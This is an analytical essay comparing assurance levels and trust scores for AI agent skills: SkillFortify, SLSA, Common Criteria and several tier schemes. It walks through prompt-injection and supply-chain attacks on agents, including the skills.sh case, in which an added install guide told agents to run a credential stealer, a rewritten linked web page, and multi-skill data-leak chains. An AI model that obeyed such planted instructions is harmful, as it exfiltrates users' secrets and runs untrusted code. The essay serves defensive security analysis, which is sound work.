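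A proof about that sentence would have to cover everything the model might do. Without a reliable way to narrow that down, the only safe assumption is that the model could make any possible tool call, so Method B proves something about the runtime instead.

SkillFortify searches a skill's instructions for commands, web addresses and suspicious phrases. But Bhardwaj excludes from his guarantee any attack that works only through the model's interpretation, such as a harmless-looking description that leads the model to do something unintended. The analyser in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) takes a similar approach, using static scanning for scripts and heuristic matching for natural language. Such matching may catch familiar phrases, but it can't establish how a model will respond to new wording.

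Software could first translate the instructions into Datalog facts or another formal language. A language model might do this well most of the time, and a reviewer would find the facts easier to check than prose. But the proof would apply to the translation rather than the original instructions. If the translator interprets "the people who need it" as the sales team, the proof remains valid even if the agent later sends the report to customers as well.

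Skill authors can reduce the problem by leaving less to interpretation. Badhe and colleagues rate a workflow with a fixed sequence of steps as verifiable before use. The sales-report author could put the recipient's address and the sending step in a script that an analyser can examine. The skill would then be less able to adapt to unusual requests, and that adaptability is often the reason for using a language model.

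### What the user still has to trust

Every proof depends on a trusted base, the components that must be correct for the result to mean anything. For these checkers, it has three main parts:

| Part | enclawed | SkillFortify |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser | The patterns, the dispatcher test and the search program | The parser that extracts operations and the rules that assign levels |
| Runtime | The dispatcher, the log and the absence of any route around them | Whatever runtime the user has, since SkillFortify doesn't enforce its limits |
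| Specification | The manifest, the capability vocabulary and the description of the gate | The declared levels and the list of eight resources |

Errors in the specification are easy to overlook because a checker can work perfectly and still give a misleading answer. For example, Metere's nine basic capabilities have no entry for reading environment variables, where many programs store passwords and API keys. A script that reads a key this way and sends it to a declared host stays within its declared set. SkillFortify has a level for environment variables, so it could report a violation, but it has no separate entry for payments, which Metere's vocabulary includes. One checker can therefore report a skill as contained while the other reports a violation, even if neither has a bug.

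The analyser and runtime need checking too. SkillFortify has 473 automated tests, some of which confirm that its levels combine as the mathematics requires, but the tests can't confirm that the parser finds every operation in a skill. Neither paper reports a machine-checked proof that its code matches its theorems.

Metere proposes naming the trusted components, auditing them once and reusing the audit. This works well for a small dispatcher that rarely changes, but less well for a pattern list, which needs new entries whenever skills start using new libraries. Each addition changes the analyser, and an earlier audit can't establish that the current list is complete. An operator who accepts a "formal" label should therefore check which version of the patterns produced it and whether anyone has tested that version on scripts like those in the skill.

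## Other grading schemes and what their labels measure

Several other schemes sort software or agent skills into a few levels, and some of their top labels sound like Metere's "formal". A level may grade a package's origin, the evidence about its behaviour, or the permissions a runtime grants it. Metere's levels grade evidence, and his runtime uses those levels to set permissions.

An operator can infer little about the other grades from a good grade of one kind. A company could build the sales-report skill on well-protected servers and sign it correctly, but the skill's script could still read the user's SSH keys.

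### SLSA: how the producer built the package

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification for protecting software against tampering on its way from the author to the user. It rests on industry consensus, which none of the schemes for skills can claim yet. Its levels depend on provenance, a record of who built a package, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA's *Build* page sets out four levels:

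| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | The package comes with provenance | Catches mistakes, such as a release from a commit that is missing from the public repository; anyone can forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the producer's build steps | Tampering during the build |

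None of these levels describes what the software does. SLSA excludes code quality and malicious producers from its scope, and gives the example of SpySheriff, a malicious program offered as anti-spyware. An L3 build platform would have protected SpySheriff from tampering during the build, but the program would still have been malicious.

For skills, SLSA would mainly help confirm that a package matches the repository somebody reviewed. This matters when a signer reads the code in a public repository and then signs the marketplace download. Signers who examine the download itself don't need this check, because Metere's signature covers the exact bytes they examined. With The Great Suspender, a browser extension, an attacker published software that didn't come from its supposed source code. Provenance from a compliant build server would have revealed the real source.

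Many skills consist only of text, so publishing one may only mean packing its files into a ZIP archive. The archive still counts as a package under SLSA, but most of the risk then comes from changes to the source. SLSA version 1.2 covers these changes in a separate Source track, where Level 2 focuses on the source's history and Level 3 on continuous technical controls. These might include two-person review, which SLSA suggests could have caught a contractor's malicious change to the cryptocurrency service SushiSwap.

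SLSA also has an engineer analyse a build platform and then trust its signing keys only up to a particular level. Metere's trust root lacks this feature.

### Common Criteria: how thoroughly evaluators checked a product

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, grade the evidence for a product's security. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023*, the European edition of the relevant part, describes seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), each a predefined package of requirements. They range from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested".

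Evaluators assess each product against its Security Target, a document that sets out the product's security features. A higher EAL means they evaluated those features more thoroughly. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) warns that a product with a higher EAL isn't necessarily more secure than one with a lower EAL, since their Security Targets may differ.

In Metere's scheme, the declared set has the role of the Security Target. Suppose an operator is choosing between two skills:

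| Skill | Level | Declared set |
|---|---|---|
| A | Formal | Read the whole disk, contact any host |
| B | Declared | Read the sales folder |

Metere's levels rank the evidence that a skill stays within its manifest, so they can rank the risk of two skills only if their manifests are similar. Suppose skill A is proven to stay within its manifest, but the manifest allows it to send every file on the machine to a stranger. Skill B has only a signer's word that it stays within its manifest, but if the signer is right, it can do far less damage than A. An operator who compares only the levels would choose A.

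The Common Criteria also give all evaluators the same requirements for a given level. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024) quotes the standard's aim of making the results of independent evaluations comparable. Metere's tested level lacks this comparability because he sets no minimum for the trials.

EAL7's full name is "formally verified design and tested". Formal verification applies to the product's design, and evaluators still test the product. Metere's definition of the formal level requires a proof but doesn't mention the trial runs. Keeping them would be sensible because Method C doesn't check the runtime's code.

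Research systems in which agents write their own skills often have a single admission check rather than a series of levels. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) lists the kind of check each of several dozen systems uses, including unit tests, rubric-based judgements and trial runs of a task. Like NVIDIA's live evaluation, these checks mostly establish that a skill is useful.

### Permission tiers and promotion for good behaviour

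Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", propose four trust tiers. Each tier specifies what the runtime allows:

| Tier | What the runtime allows |
|---|---|
| 1. Metadata only | The agent sees the skill's name and description |
| 2. Instruction access | The agent also loads the instructions into the model's context |
| 3. Supervised execution | The skill can act, but the user approves each action or a sandbox confines it |
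| 4. Autonomous execution | The skill acts without approval for each action, within preset limits and under monitoring |

Untrusted skills start at Tier 1. Moving a skill to a higher tier takes an explicit decision and a provenance check, and the runtime has to enforce the change so that the skill can't promote itself through its own description.

Tier 2 gives less protection than its name suggests. Once the instructions are in the context, they can lead the model to use tools it already has. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the tier then effectively becomes Tier 3 unless the runtime requires separate approval for tool calls.

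A skill that behaves reliably at Tier 3 over multiple uses may move to Tier 4, while a single safety violation should trigger a demotion. The survey doesn't specify how many uses are enough. If an operator promotes the sales-report skill after 20 clean runs, those runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, by the same calculation as for Metere's trials. An attacker could also write the skill to behave for 20 runs and copy the customer list on the 21st, when nobody has to approve its actions.

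Metere forbids the runtime to raise a skill's level during a session, which prevents this kind of automatic promotion. An operator can still use the logs of past sessions as evidence for a higher level, but has to vouch for the skill by signing a new manifest before the next session. The disadvantage is that a skill with a long clean record causes as many prompts as one installed yesterday until someone signs.

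Jiang's team handles demotion better than Metere, who describes no way to demote a declared skill that starts to misbehave during a session. An operator who loses trust in the skill would presumably have to end the session. A safer rule would let the runtime lower a skill's level at any time but raise it only between sessions.

### Xu and Yan's gates

A tier can also require particular checks. Xu and Yan (2026), in *Agent Skills for Large Language Models*, propose four, which they call gates:

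- **G1:** Software scans the skill for known dangerous patterns and checks its dependencies.
- **G2:** A language model looks for mismatches between the skill's stated purpose and its instructions.
- **G3:** A sandbox runs the skill and records its side effects.
- **G4:** Software compares the capabilities in the manifest with the behaviour observed in G3.

The gates and some human reviews determine the tier:

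| Tier | Required checks | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, unvetted | G1 | Instructions only, no tools, full isolation |
| T2, community-reviewed | G1, G2 and a community audit | Read-only tools with user confirmation, no code execution |
| T3, organisation-vetted | G1 to G3 and an administrator's approval | Declared tools, limited file access, no network |
| T4, vendor-certified | G1 to G4 and a vendor review | Full tool access, code execution and network access |

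Xu and Yan present this as a governance proposal that nobody has validated empirically. Its lowest level is stricter than Metere's because an unvetted skill gets no tools, whereas Metere's unverified skills can read files without approval. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model sees a T1 skill's instructions, since one passage says it sees only the metadata. This affects how isolated the skill is, because instructions can influence the model even if the skill has no tools of its own.

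The tier table requires G4, which compares a skill's manifest with its behaviour, only for T4 skills, which get full access anyway. This is odd because T3 skills may use only their declared tools, so their permissions depend on an accurate manifest. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and Yan describe a better arrangement for companies, in which G3 and G4 apply to every skill that requests scripts, file access or a network connection.

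T4 also grants far more access than T3. If the sales-report script has to contact a mail server, it needs T4, which gives it access to every other tool as well. Metere's manifest can permit a single address and nothing else.

Skills with clean histories can also move up in this scheme, but it isn't clear whether they must still pass the higher tier's gates. If they don't have to, a T3 skill could gain full access without anyone checking its manifest.

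### SkillFortify's trust score

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify, whose analyser infers what a skill can access, also combines origin and behaviour in a single number. Four signals range from 0 to 1:

- **Provenance, *P*:** 0 for an unsigned skill by an anonymous author, 1 for one with an organisation's signature, a verified identity and reproducible builds.
- **Behaviour, *B*:** 0 if the analyser finds critical capability violations, 1 if it finds nothing.
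- **Community, *C*:** 0 for a new skill without users, 1 for a widely used, mature skill without reported issues.
- **History, *H*:** 0 for a record of security incidents, 1 for a clean record.

With the default weights, the trust score is

*T* = 0.3*P* + 0.3*B* + 0.2*C* + 0.2*H*

Bhardwaj then divides the scores into four levels. A skill is "unsigned" below 0.25, "signed" from 0.25, "community verified" from 0.50 and "formally verified" from 0.75. He describes skills at the top level as having passed formal analysis, but the formula tests only the total. This produces some strange labels:

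| Skill | *P* | *B* | *C* | *H* | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and signed, poor analysis result | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | Formally verified |
| Popular and signed, critical violation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | Community verified |
| Anonymous and new, clean analysis | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Community verified |
| Anonymous and unused, clean analysis, past incidents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Signed |

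A skill with perfect provenance, community and history already has 0.70, so it needs a behaviour score of only 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.17, to count as formally verified. The scheme also labels the anonymous new skill "community verified" although it has no community, and the skill in the bottom row "signed" although it has no signature. The new skill gets 0.2 for a clean history, perhaps only because nobody has had time to find a problem.

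Bhardwaj suggests that a company could require at least the "community verified" level for production. The popular skill with a critical violation would meet that requirement, and only a separate limit on its capabilities could keep it out.

Operators can change the weights, but this helps only partly. Even if behaviour had all the weight, a skill would need only 0.75 on that signal to get the top label. A minimum for each signal would work better, with the top level reserved for skills that pass the analysis.

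Bhardwaj models his levels on SLSA, which he describes as having four levels, L1 to L4. He maps these to skills, with basic provenance at the bottom and formal verification of behaviour, which is his addition, at the top. SLSA's initial draft had a fourth level, but its requirements, such as reproducible builds and fixed versions of dependencies, concerned the build process. The current Build track ends at L3, and a new L4 is only an idea for a future version.

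### Dependencies and decay

A skill may depend on other skills, and SkillFortify lowers its score accordingly. The effective score is the skill's own score multiplied by the lowest score among all its direct and indirect dependencies:

*T*_eff(*s*) = *T*(*s*) × min *T*(*d*)

If a skill with a score of 0.90 has dependencies with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, its effective score is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. A skill without dependencies keeps its own score.

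Taking the minimum avoids counting a dependency twice when two other dependencies share it. But it also ignores the number of dependencies, so one dependency with a score of 0.80 lowers the result as much as fifty with that score, although fifty offer many more chances for something to go wrong. Multiplying the scores can also lower a skill's label. Two skills with scores of 0.80 are each "formally verified" on their own, but if one depends on the other, the dependent skill's effective score is 0.64 and its label becomes "community verified".

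SLSA deliberately leaves dependencies out of a package's level. If every dependency had to reach the same level first, work would have to start at the beginning of the supply chain, with the least risky components. Separate levels let producers improve in parallel, but users have to check the dependencies themselves. SkillFortify's formula is more useful as a warning, though the final number doesn't show which skill lowered it.

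The score also falls with time since the last update. After *t* days, SkillFortify multiplies it by e^(−0.01*t*), which halves it about every 69 days. A skill with a score of 0.80 drops below the threshold for "formally verified" after

ln(0.80 / 0.75) / 0.01 ≈ 6.5 days

although nobody has changed its code. It becomes merely "signed" after 47 days and "unsigned" after about 116, even if its signature is still valid. A perfect score of 1 keeps the top label for less than 29 days.

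Bhardwaj justifies the decay with evidence that unmaintained open-source packages are much more likely to contain unpatched vulnerabilities after three to six months. That is a good reason to warn users about old skills, but not to remove a label within a week. An update makes SkillFortify re-evaluate the skill and restarts the decay. So an author can keep the label by making a trivial change every few days or weeks, while a finished skill that needs no changes loses it.

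### What the monotonicity theorem guarantees

Bhardwaj proves that better evidence never lowers a skill's score. Suppose that at least one signal rises and none falls. The change in the score is

0.3Δ*P* + 0.3Δ*B* + 0.2Δ*C* + 0.2Δ*H*

and since none of these terms is negative, neither is the total. An author who signs a skill or fixes a vulnerability therefore never loses points for it. Bhardwaj considers this essential for adoption, and it would indeed be hard to defend a score without this property.

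But every weighted average with non-negative weights has it, including one that gives all the weight to popularity. The theorem can't show that the weights are sensible or that a label matches the evidence. It also doesn't cover several common situations:

- **One signal rises while another falls.** If a new skill becomes very popular and *C* goes from 0 to 1, the extra 0.2 cancels out a fall in *B* of two-thirds.
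- **A dependency changes.** The result for effective scores assumes that the dependencies' scores stay the same.
- **Time passes.** The decay lowers the score even when all four signals are constant.
- **The evidence is fake.** Jiang and colleagues report that ClawHub's most-downloaded skill had nine vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and owed its ranking partly to 4,000 faked downloads. If SkillFortify counted those downloads as usage, they would raise the score just as real ones do.

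### When to use a score and when to use a level

Scores are useful for ranking. If ten skills are all at the declared level, an operator can't use Metere's scheme to choose between them, whereas a score can reflect partial evidence such as a verified author or a clean record. Bhardwaj describes how an installer could use scores to choose among the combinations of skill versions that meet its requirements. It would prefer the combination whose lowest effective score is highest, and would find it by raising the minimum score until no valid combination remained.

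A score can also help decide which skills a person should examine. Jiang's team describes an auditing tool that rates skills from 0 to 100, labels those above 80 "safe" and those below 30 "malicious", and leaves the rest for human review. The evidence for these cut-offs is thin. Its developers tested the tool on 39 cases, including 4 attacks that VirusTotal had missed, and found no false positives. Even if the other 35 cases were all legitimate skills, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 8%.

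Fixed levels are better than a numeric score for deciding what a skill may do, because an auditor can check each requirement separately, such as whether a signer with the right authority attested the skill. To audit a score of 0.76, the auditor has to recover the four signals behind it and decide whether each number was reasonable.

Levels also make it easier to act when the evidence for a skill weakens. If an operator learns that the trial runs for a tested skill were faulty, the skill no longer qualifies and the operator can withdraw the level. Under SkillFortify's score, an otherwise perfect skill would keep the label "formally verified" even if its behaviour signal fell from 1 to 0.2.

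SLSA puts different kinds of evidence in separate tracks and recommends defining each level by a concrete result, such as stopping a particular class of threats. A skill marketplace could also use separate tracks, with one grade for the build and another for the evidence about behaviour, so popularity could never make up for a failed analysis. Operators could require a minimum in each track and use a score only to choose among the skills that qualify. Separate tracks add complexity, which is why SLSA's guidance treats a new track as a last resort.

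The table compares the top label in each scheme.

| Scheme | Top label | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA Build track | L3 | Signed provenance from a hardened build platform | The producer may have written malicious software |
| Common Criteria | EAL7, "formally verified design and tested" | The most thorough of seven evaluations against the product's Security Target | Threats that the Security Target doesn't cover |
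| Jiang and colleagues | Tier 4, autonomous execution | A provenance check and reliable behaviour over an unspecified number of supervised uses | Harmful behaviour that starts after the promotion |
| Xu and Yan | T4, vendor-certified | All four gates and a vendor review | Anything the checks missed, with full access to tools and the network |
| Bhardwaj's SkillFortify | L3, "formally verified" | An effective score of at least 0.75, with no minimum for behaviour | Serious findings in the behaviour analysis |
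| Metere | Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared set | Harm within the declared set, and errors in the analyser or runtime |

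## Whether a level still holds after updates, remote content and combination

An assurance level rests on evidence about the exact files examined on a particular date, often with a specific model and runtime. But authors release new versions, the web pages a skill reads change, users install more skills, and operators switch models. After each change, the operator has to work out whether the old evidence still applies.

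### Updates

In Metere's scheme, an updated skill loses its level automatically. The signature covers the skill's exact bytes, so a changed skill doesn't load until somebody signs the new version. Metere also ties the tested level to the hash of the manifest that went through the trials, so a signer must rerun the trials to keep that level.

However, the manifest doesn't show whether the signer did so. A pipeline could copy the word "tested" from version 4 to version 5 and sign the result, and the runtime would accept it. A signer could save time by reviewing only the differences between the two versions. This may work for a small change to a script, but it is riskier for instructions because one new sentence can change how a model interprets the rest.

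The rising version number blocks an old release only if the runtime has already seen a newer one, so a newly installed runtime would accept the old release. Metere also doesn't specify how the runtime can tell that two manifests are versions of the same skill, since none of the five mandatory fields is a name.

The agent may not edit a loaded skill during a session without human approval. Any attempt counts as an irreversible call, and the log records the hashes of the content before and after the edit. Even if a human approves the edit, the edited skill counts as new, and somebody must verify it before the next session.

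A script running as a separate process could still change SKILL.md on disk without making a tool call. The signature check would catch this at the next startup. But runtimes read a skill's full instructions only when a task needs them, which may be hours after the check. The runtime could close this gap by keeping the verified copy in memory or hashing each file again just before using it. Metere requires the runtime to intercept such edits but doesn't explain how.

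A skill changed after signing fails to load mainly because of the signature, which gives the same protection at every level. Metere claims that, at the formal level, repeating Method A when the skill loads "categorically" blocks such changes. But Method A only lists what the scripts could do, so on its own it would miss a rewritten instruction.

### The skills.sh case

An attack on the marketplace skills.sh shows why pinning matters. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened in July and August 2026:

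- **2 July:** The attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name.
- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh. They were identical to the real ones and harmless.
- **11 July:** The attacker added an installation guide that told agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys. The skills were trending on the marketplace that day.
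- **2 August:** Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

By then, this one family of related skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total. Nobody knows how many victims there were, and the total isn't a count of them because it combines installs of several skills and the counter doesn't track unique users.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks.

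A scanner that passed the skills on 5 July would have been right, but its result would have been out of date six days later. If an operator had signed the harmless copy, Metere's runtime would have rejected the malicious version, provided the signature covered the secondary document where the attacker put the command. The agent was supposed to open that document only when it needed to install Paperclip. Metere describes the signed content as "typically" SKILL.md and the scripts it refers to, which may leave out a document like this. An operator should sign the whole directory, as NVIDIA does.

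Signing would not have helped an operator who first examined the skills after 11 July and read only the main files. Removing the skills from the marketplace did not delete existing copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users have to delete those themselves.

### Content outside the package

A skill's behaviour can also change when its files stay the same. Suppose the sales-report skill tells the agent to follow a formatting guide on a website. The signature covers the guide's address but not its text, so whoever controls the page can change the agent's instructions at any time. In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated this with a harmless skill. The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, and AIR then rewrote the linked page. AIR reported that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but this figure is unconfirmed (The Hacker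 News, 2026).

How far a level limits the damage depends on what the rewritten page asks for. Suppose the manifest lets the skill read the sales folder, email the team and contact `guide.example.com`. The table assumes that a network request counts as irreversible, since nobody can recall data once it has been sent. (Metere's examples of irreversible effects include emails and public posts, but not ordinary network requests.)

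| Request on the rewritten page | Unverified | Declared or tested | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the sales figures to `guide.example.com` | A human decides | Runs without a prompt | Runs without a prompt |
| Email the figures to a stranger | A human decides | A human decides, or the gate refuses | The dispatcher refuses |
| Start a downloaded program | A human decides | A human decides, or the gate refuses | The dispatcher refuses |

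In the top row, the higher levels protect the user less than the unverified level does. Because a signer vouched for the package, the runtime lets a page the signer never saw use the package's permissions without a prompt. The session check at the tested and formal levels doesn't help, because reading and sending the figures changes none of the files it monitors.

The bottom row holds only if the manifest doesn't allow the skill to start general-purpose programs. If the manifest lists a shell, the downloaded program may run without a prompt at every level above unverified, and only a sandbox would limit what that program does.

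The simplest remedy is to copy the guide into the package, so that the signature covers it. The copy may become outdated, but somebody has to sign each new version before agents follow it. Copying doesn't work for content that has to be current, such as exchange rates or incoming emails.

### Two contained skills and a leak

Even if every skill stays within its declared set, a collection of skills can leak data. Suppose skill A may read private files and skill B may contact one network host:

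*D*_A = {`fs.read(private/)`}
*D*_B = {`net.egress(host)`}

Following skill A, the model reads a private file, and the contents enter its context. Following skill B, it then includes them in a request to the host. Let *X*_A and *X*_B be the effects of the two skills. Both are contained, so

*X*_A ∪ *X*_B ⊆ *D*_A ∪ *D*_B

This is true, but it shows only that each effect was on one of the two lists. The leak consists of two permitted effects and a flow of data between them, and neither manifest has an entry for the flow.

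*Scan Before You Install* (2026) notes that the data can also travel through shared files and successive skill calls, as well as through shared context. In its example, a backup skill copies SSH and cloud keys into a shared cache, and a debugging skill then exposes them. Both skills have a legitimate purpose, but a hostile web page could lead an agent to use one after the other.

One skill's output can influence a decision without passing on any secret. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes an upstream skill whose endorsement or audit finding affects what the agent does with a later skill. For example, if a code-checking skill reports that a project looks safe, the agent may take this as permission to deploy it. A list of capabilities can't express this kind of influence.

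### How common risky combinations are

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,520 skills from ClawHub for ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. On their own, 651 of the skills had none of these combinations. But when those skills were paired, 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs had at least one.

That percentage greatly overstates the real risk, because the team detected capabilities by matching text patterns. A human reviewer checked 200 of the flagged cases with help from two language models. After weighting, the team estimated that 18.2% of flagged cases were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Under a further assumption about how the cases overlap, this is about 4% of all pairs.

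At a rate of 4%, a user with 20 skills would have about eight risky pairs out of 190 on average. This estimate assumes that the user picked the skills at random from the 651 and that the runtime doesn't isolate skills from one another.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* looks for combinations of skills that an outsider could exploit. Its tool, KnotScryer, links two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output and pass it to the second as input, and the data types match. Among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked clean, it found 612 dangerous chains. The attacks worked in 79.2% of tests on average, across three agent frameworks and three models. In one chain, a skill for inspecting GitLab projects read a stranger's public comment, which led the agent to use a deployment skill to install and run a project.

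Of the 612 chains, only 13.7% consisted entirely of skills that a separate scanner rated safe. Each of the others contained at least one skill that might have prompted a closer look when checked on its own.

### Does the formal level eliminate leakage between skills?

Metere claims that a level still holds when skills are combined. In his example, an attacker tries to get skill A, which can't make payments, to cooperate with skill B, which can. He argues that the attack fails because the runtime checks each skill against its own manifest, and permissions don't pass from one skill to another.

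The argument covers permissions but not the movement of data. In the example with the private file, skill A never gains network access and skill B never gains access to the file. The dispatcher correctly allows both calls, but the file still leaves the machine. The claim that the leakage is "eliminated" is therefore wrong for this kind of leak.

Even the claim about permissions holds only if the runtime can identify which skill each call belongs to. A tool call in Metere's design contains an operation, its arguments and a reason, but no skill name. Metere applies the rules of whichever skill is "the active context", although the model's context may contain instructions from several skills. If the runtime accepts any capability that any loaded skill declares, skill A's instructions can use skill B's permissions. If the runtime instead relies on the model to label each call with a skill, a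 hijacked model can choose a skill that has the required permission.

The problem is worse when the skills have different levels. Suppose an unverified skill tells the agent to pay a supplier with a declared payment skill. The payment is in the payment skill's declared set, so it runs without a prompt even though an unverified skill requested it. A safer rule would require approval for every irreversible call while an unverified skill's instructions are in the context. But users who mix verified and unverified skills would then see many of the prompts the scheme is supposed to remove.

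### What information-flow labels would add

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common kinds of label. Confidentiality labels indicate who may see the data, and integrity labels indicate whether its source is trusted. Before each tool call, the runtime checks the labels on the context and arguments against a policy.

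For skills A and B, this would work as follows:

1. The runtime labels everything in the private folder "private".
2. The model reads a file and writes a summary, which inherits the label.
3. The model tries to send the summary to skill B's host. The policy allows only public data to go there, so the runtime refuses the call, although skill B's manifest lists the host.

Integrity labels help with the rewritten web page. If the page is labeled untrusted, anything the model derives from it is untrusted too, and a payment tool can refuse it. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a summary of an untrusted email, which stays untrusted, so an attacker can't make text trusted by having the model rephrase it.

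The main drawback is that labels spread. In the basic design of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read. This is sound but can be too strict, because after reading one private file the agent may be unable to send even an unrelated public message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses the extreme case, "label explosion", in which all data ends up with every label. It also notes that agents sometimes have good reasons to follow outside documentation. Some systems reduce the problem by giving untrusted data to a second model without tools, instead of to the model that plans the work.

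In Metere's scheme, every manifest has a secrecy label, and his guidelines require labels on all tool inputs and outputs. But his rules for the gate depend on the capability, its target and the skill's level, and don't compare a piece of data's label with its destination. Adding that comparison would stop the leak from skill A to skill B, but an untrusted page could still trigger a payment because Bell–LaPadula labels cover secrecy, not integrity. Metere calls his rule for combining labels "correct but blunt" and leaves open how a runtime could safely lower a label.

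### A new model or runtime

When an operator switches to a new model or updates the runtime, some of the evidence for a level survives and some doesn't:

| Evidence | New model, same runtime | New runtime, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Survives | Survives |
| Signer's review of the scripts | Survives | Survives if the language version and libraries stay the same |
| Signer's review of the instructions | Needs another look | Needs another look if the tools differ |
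| Trial runs | Need repeating | Need repeating |
| Method A (scripts) | Survives | Survives if the language version and libraries stay the same |
| Method B (dispatch function) | Survives | Needs repeating |
| Method C (gate and log) | Survives | Needs repeating if the design of the gate or log has changed |

The result of a trial run depends on the model, because the model decides which calls to make. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models direct requests to download and run a program, with the same kinds of skills installed. Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials and completed the sequence of calls in 36 of them. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. A trial with Sonnet alone would have revealed little about what Haiku would do.

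The skills made less difference in this experiment. A separate comparison kept the request the same and varied the installed skills, and compliance was highest with no skills installed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of differences between models than of danger from particular pairs. Models also differed in KnotScryer's tests, where only about 46% of the successful chains worked with all three.

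The manifest has no field for the model used in the trials, so a skill keeps its tested level after a model upgrade. Operators should record the model's version themselves and repeat the trials when it changes. This is harder with a hosted model if the provider changes it without renaming it.

The formal proof assumes the model is adversarial, so it still holds if only the model changes. This is the formal level's clearest advantage over the tested level. But the proof covers only which calls are possible. A new model may be easier to trick into misusing a declared permission, which would increase the user's risk without invalidating the proof.

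A script may also import a library that isn't part of the signed package, and a new release of that library may contact a new host. Repeating Method A at load won't reveal the change if it relies on an old table of library functions. Pinning each library to an exact version in the package would avoid this.

### Revoking a signer during a session

An agent may be running a skill when its operator learns that an attacker has stolen the key used to sign it. Metere thinks the runtime should remove the skill at the next gate event instead of letting it finish, but he lists the details as an open problem.

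His own rules make this difficult, because the lock that stops an attacker from adding a trusted signer also stops the operator from removing one. A separate revocation list could solve this if its entries could only remove trust. The runtime would have to authenticate each entry, or an attacker could disable skills by sending false entries.

Removing a skill from a running session is harder than refusing to load it:

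- The skill's instructions are already in the model's context and may influence later calls, even after the runtime has withdrawn the skill's permissions.
- A script that the skill started may still be running as a separate process.
- The runtime can roll back changes in its undo buffer, but it can't recall emails or payments.
- Stopping halfway through a task, such as a change to a database's structure, may cause damage of its own.

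If a key is stolen, the safest response is probably to end the session, stop every process it started and begin again without the skill. The operator also has to find whatever else depended on the key. Zou and colleagues similarly list the lack of cascading revocation among the causes of abuse when agents delegate authority to one another.

Metere suggests borrowing methods from web certificates, such as published revocation lists and short lifetimes. Manifests in his scheme have no expiry date, so a level lasts until somebody withdraws it, whereas SkillFortify's score falls with age. If signing keys expired after 24 hours and the runtime checked them only at startup, a stolen key could start new sessions for up to a day, and a session that began just before the deadline could run long after it. Checking at every gate event would close that gap, but the runtime would need a rule for what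 to do when it can't reach the revocation service.

If the signing key is safe and only one skill is bad, the signer can publish a new version of that skill marked unverified. Any runtime that receives the new version will reject the old one at the next startup, but one that never receives it will keep loading the old skill at its old level.
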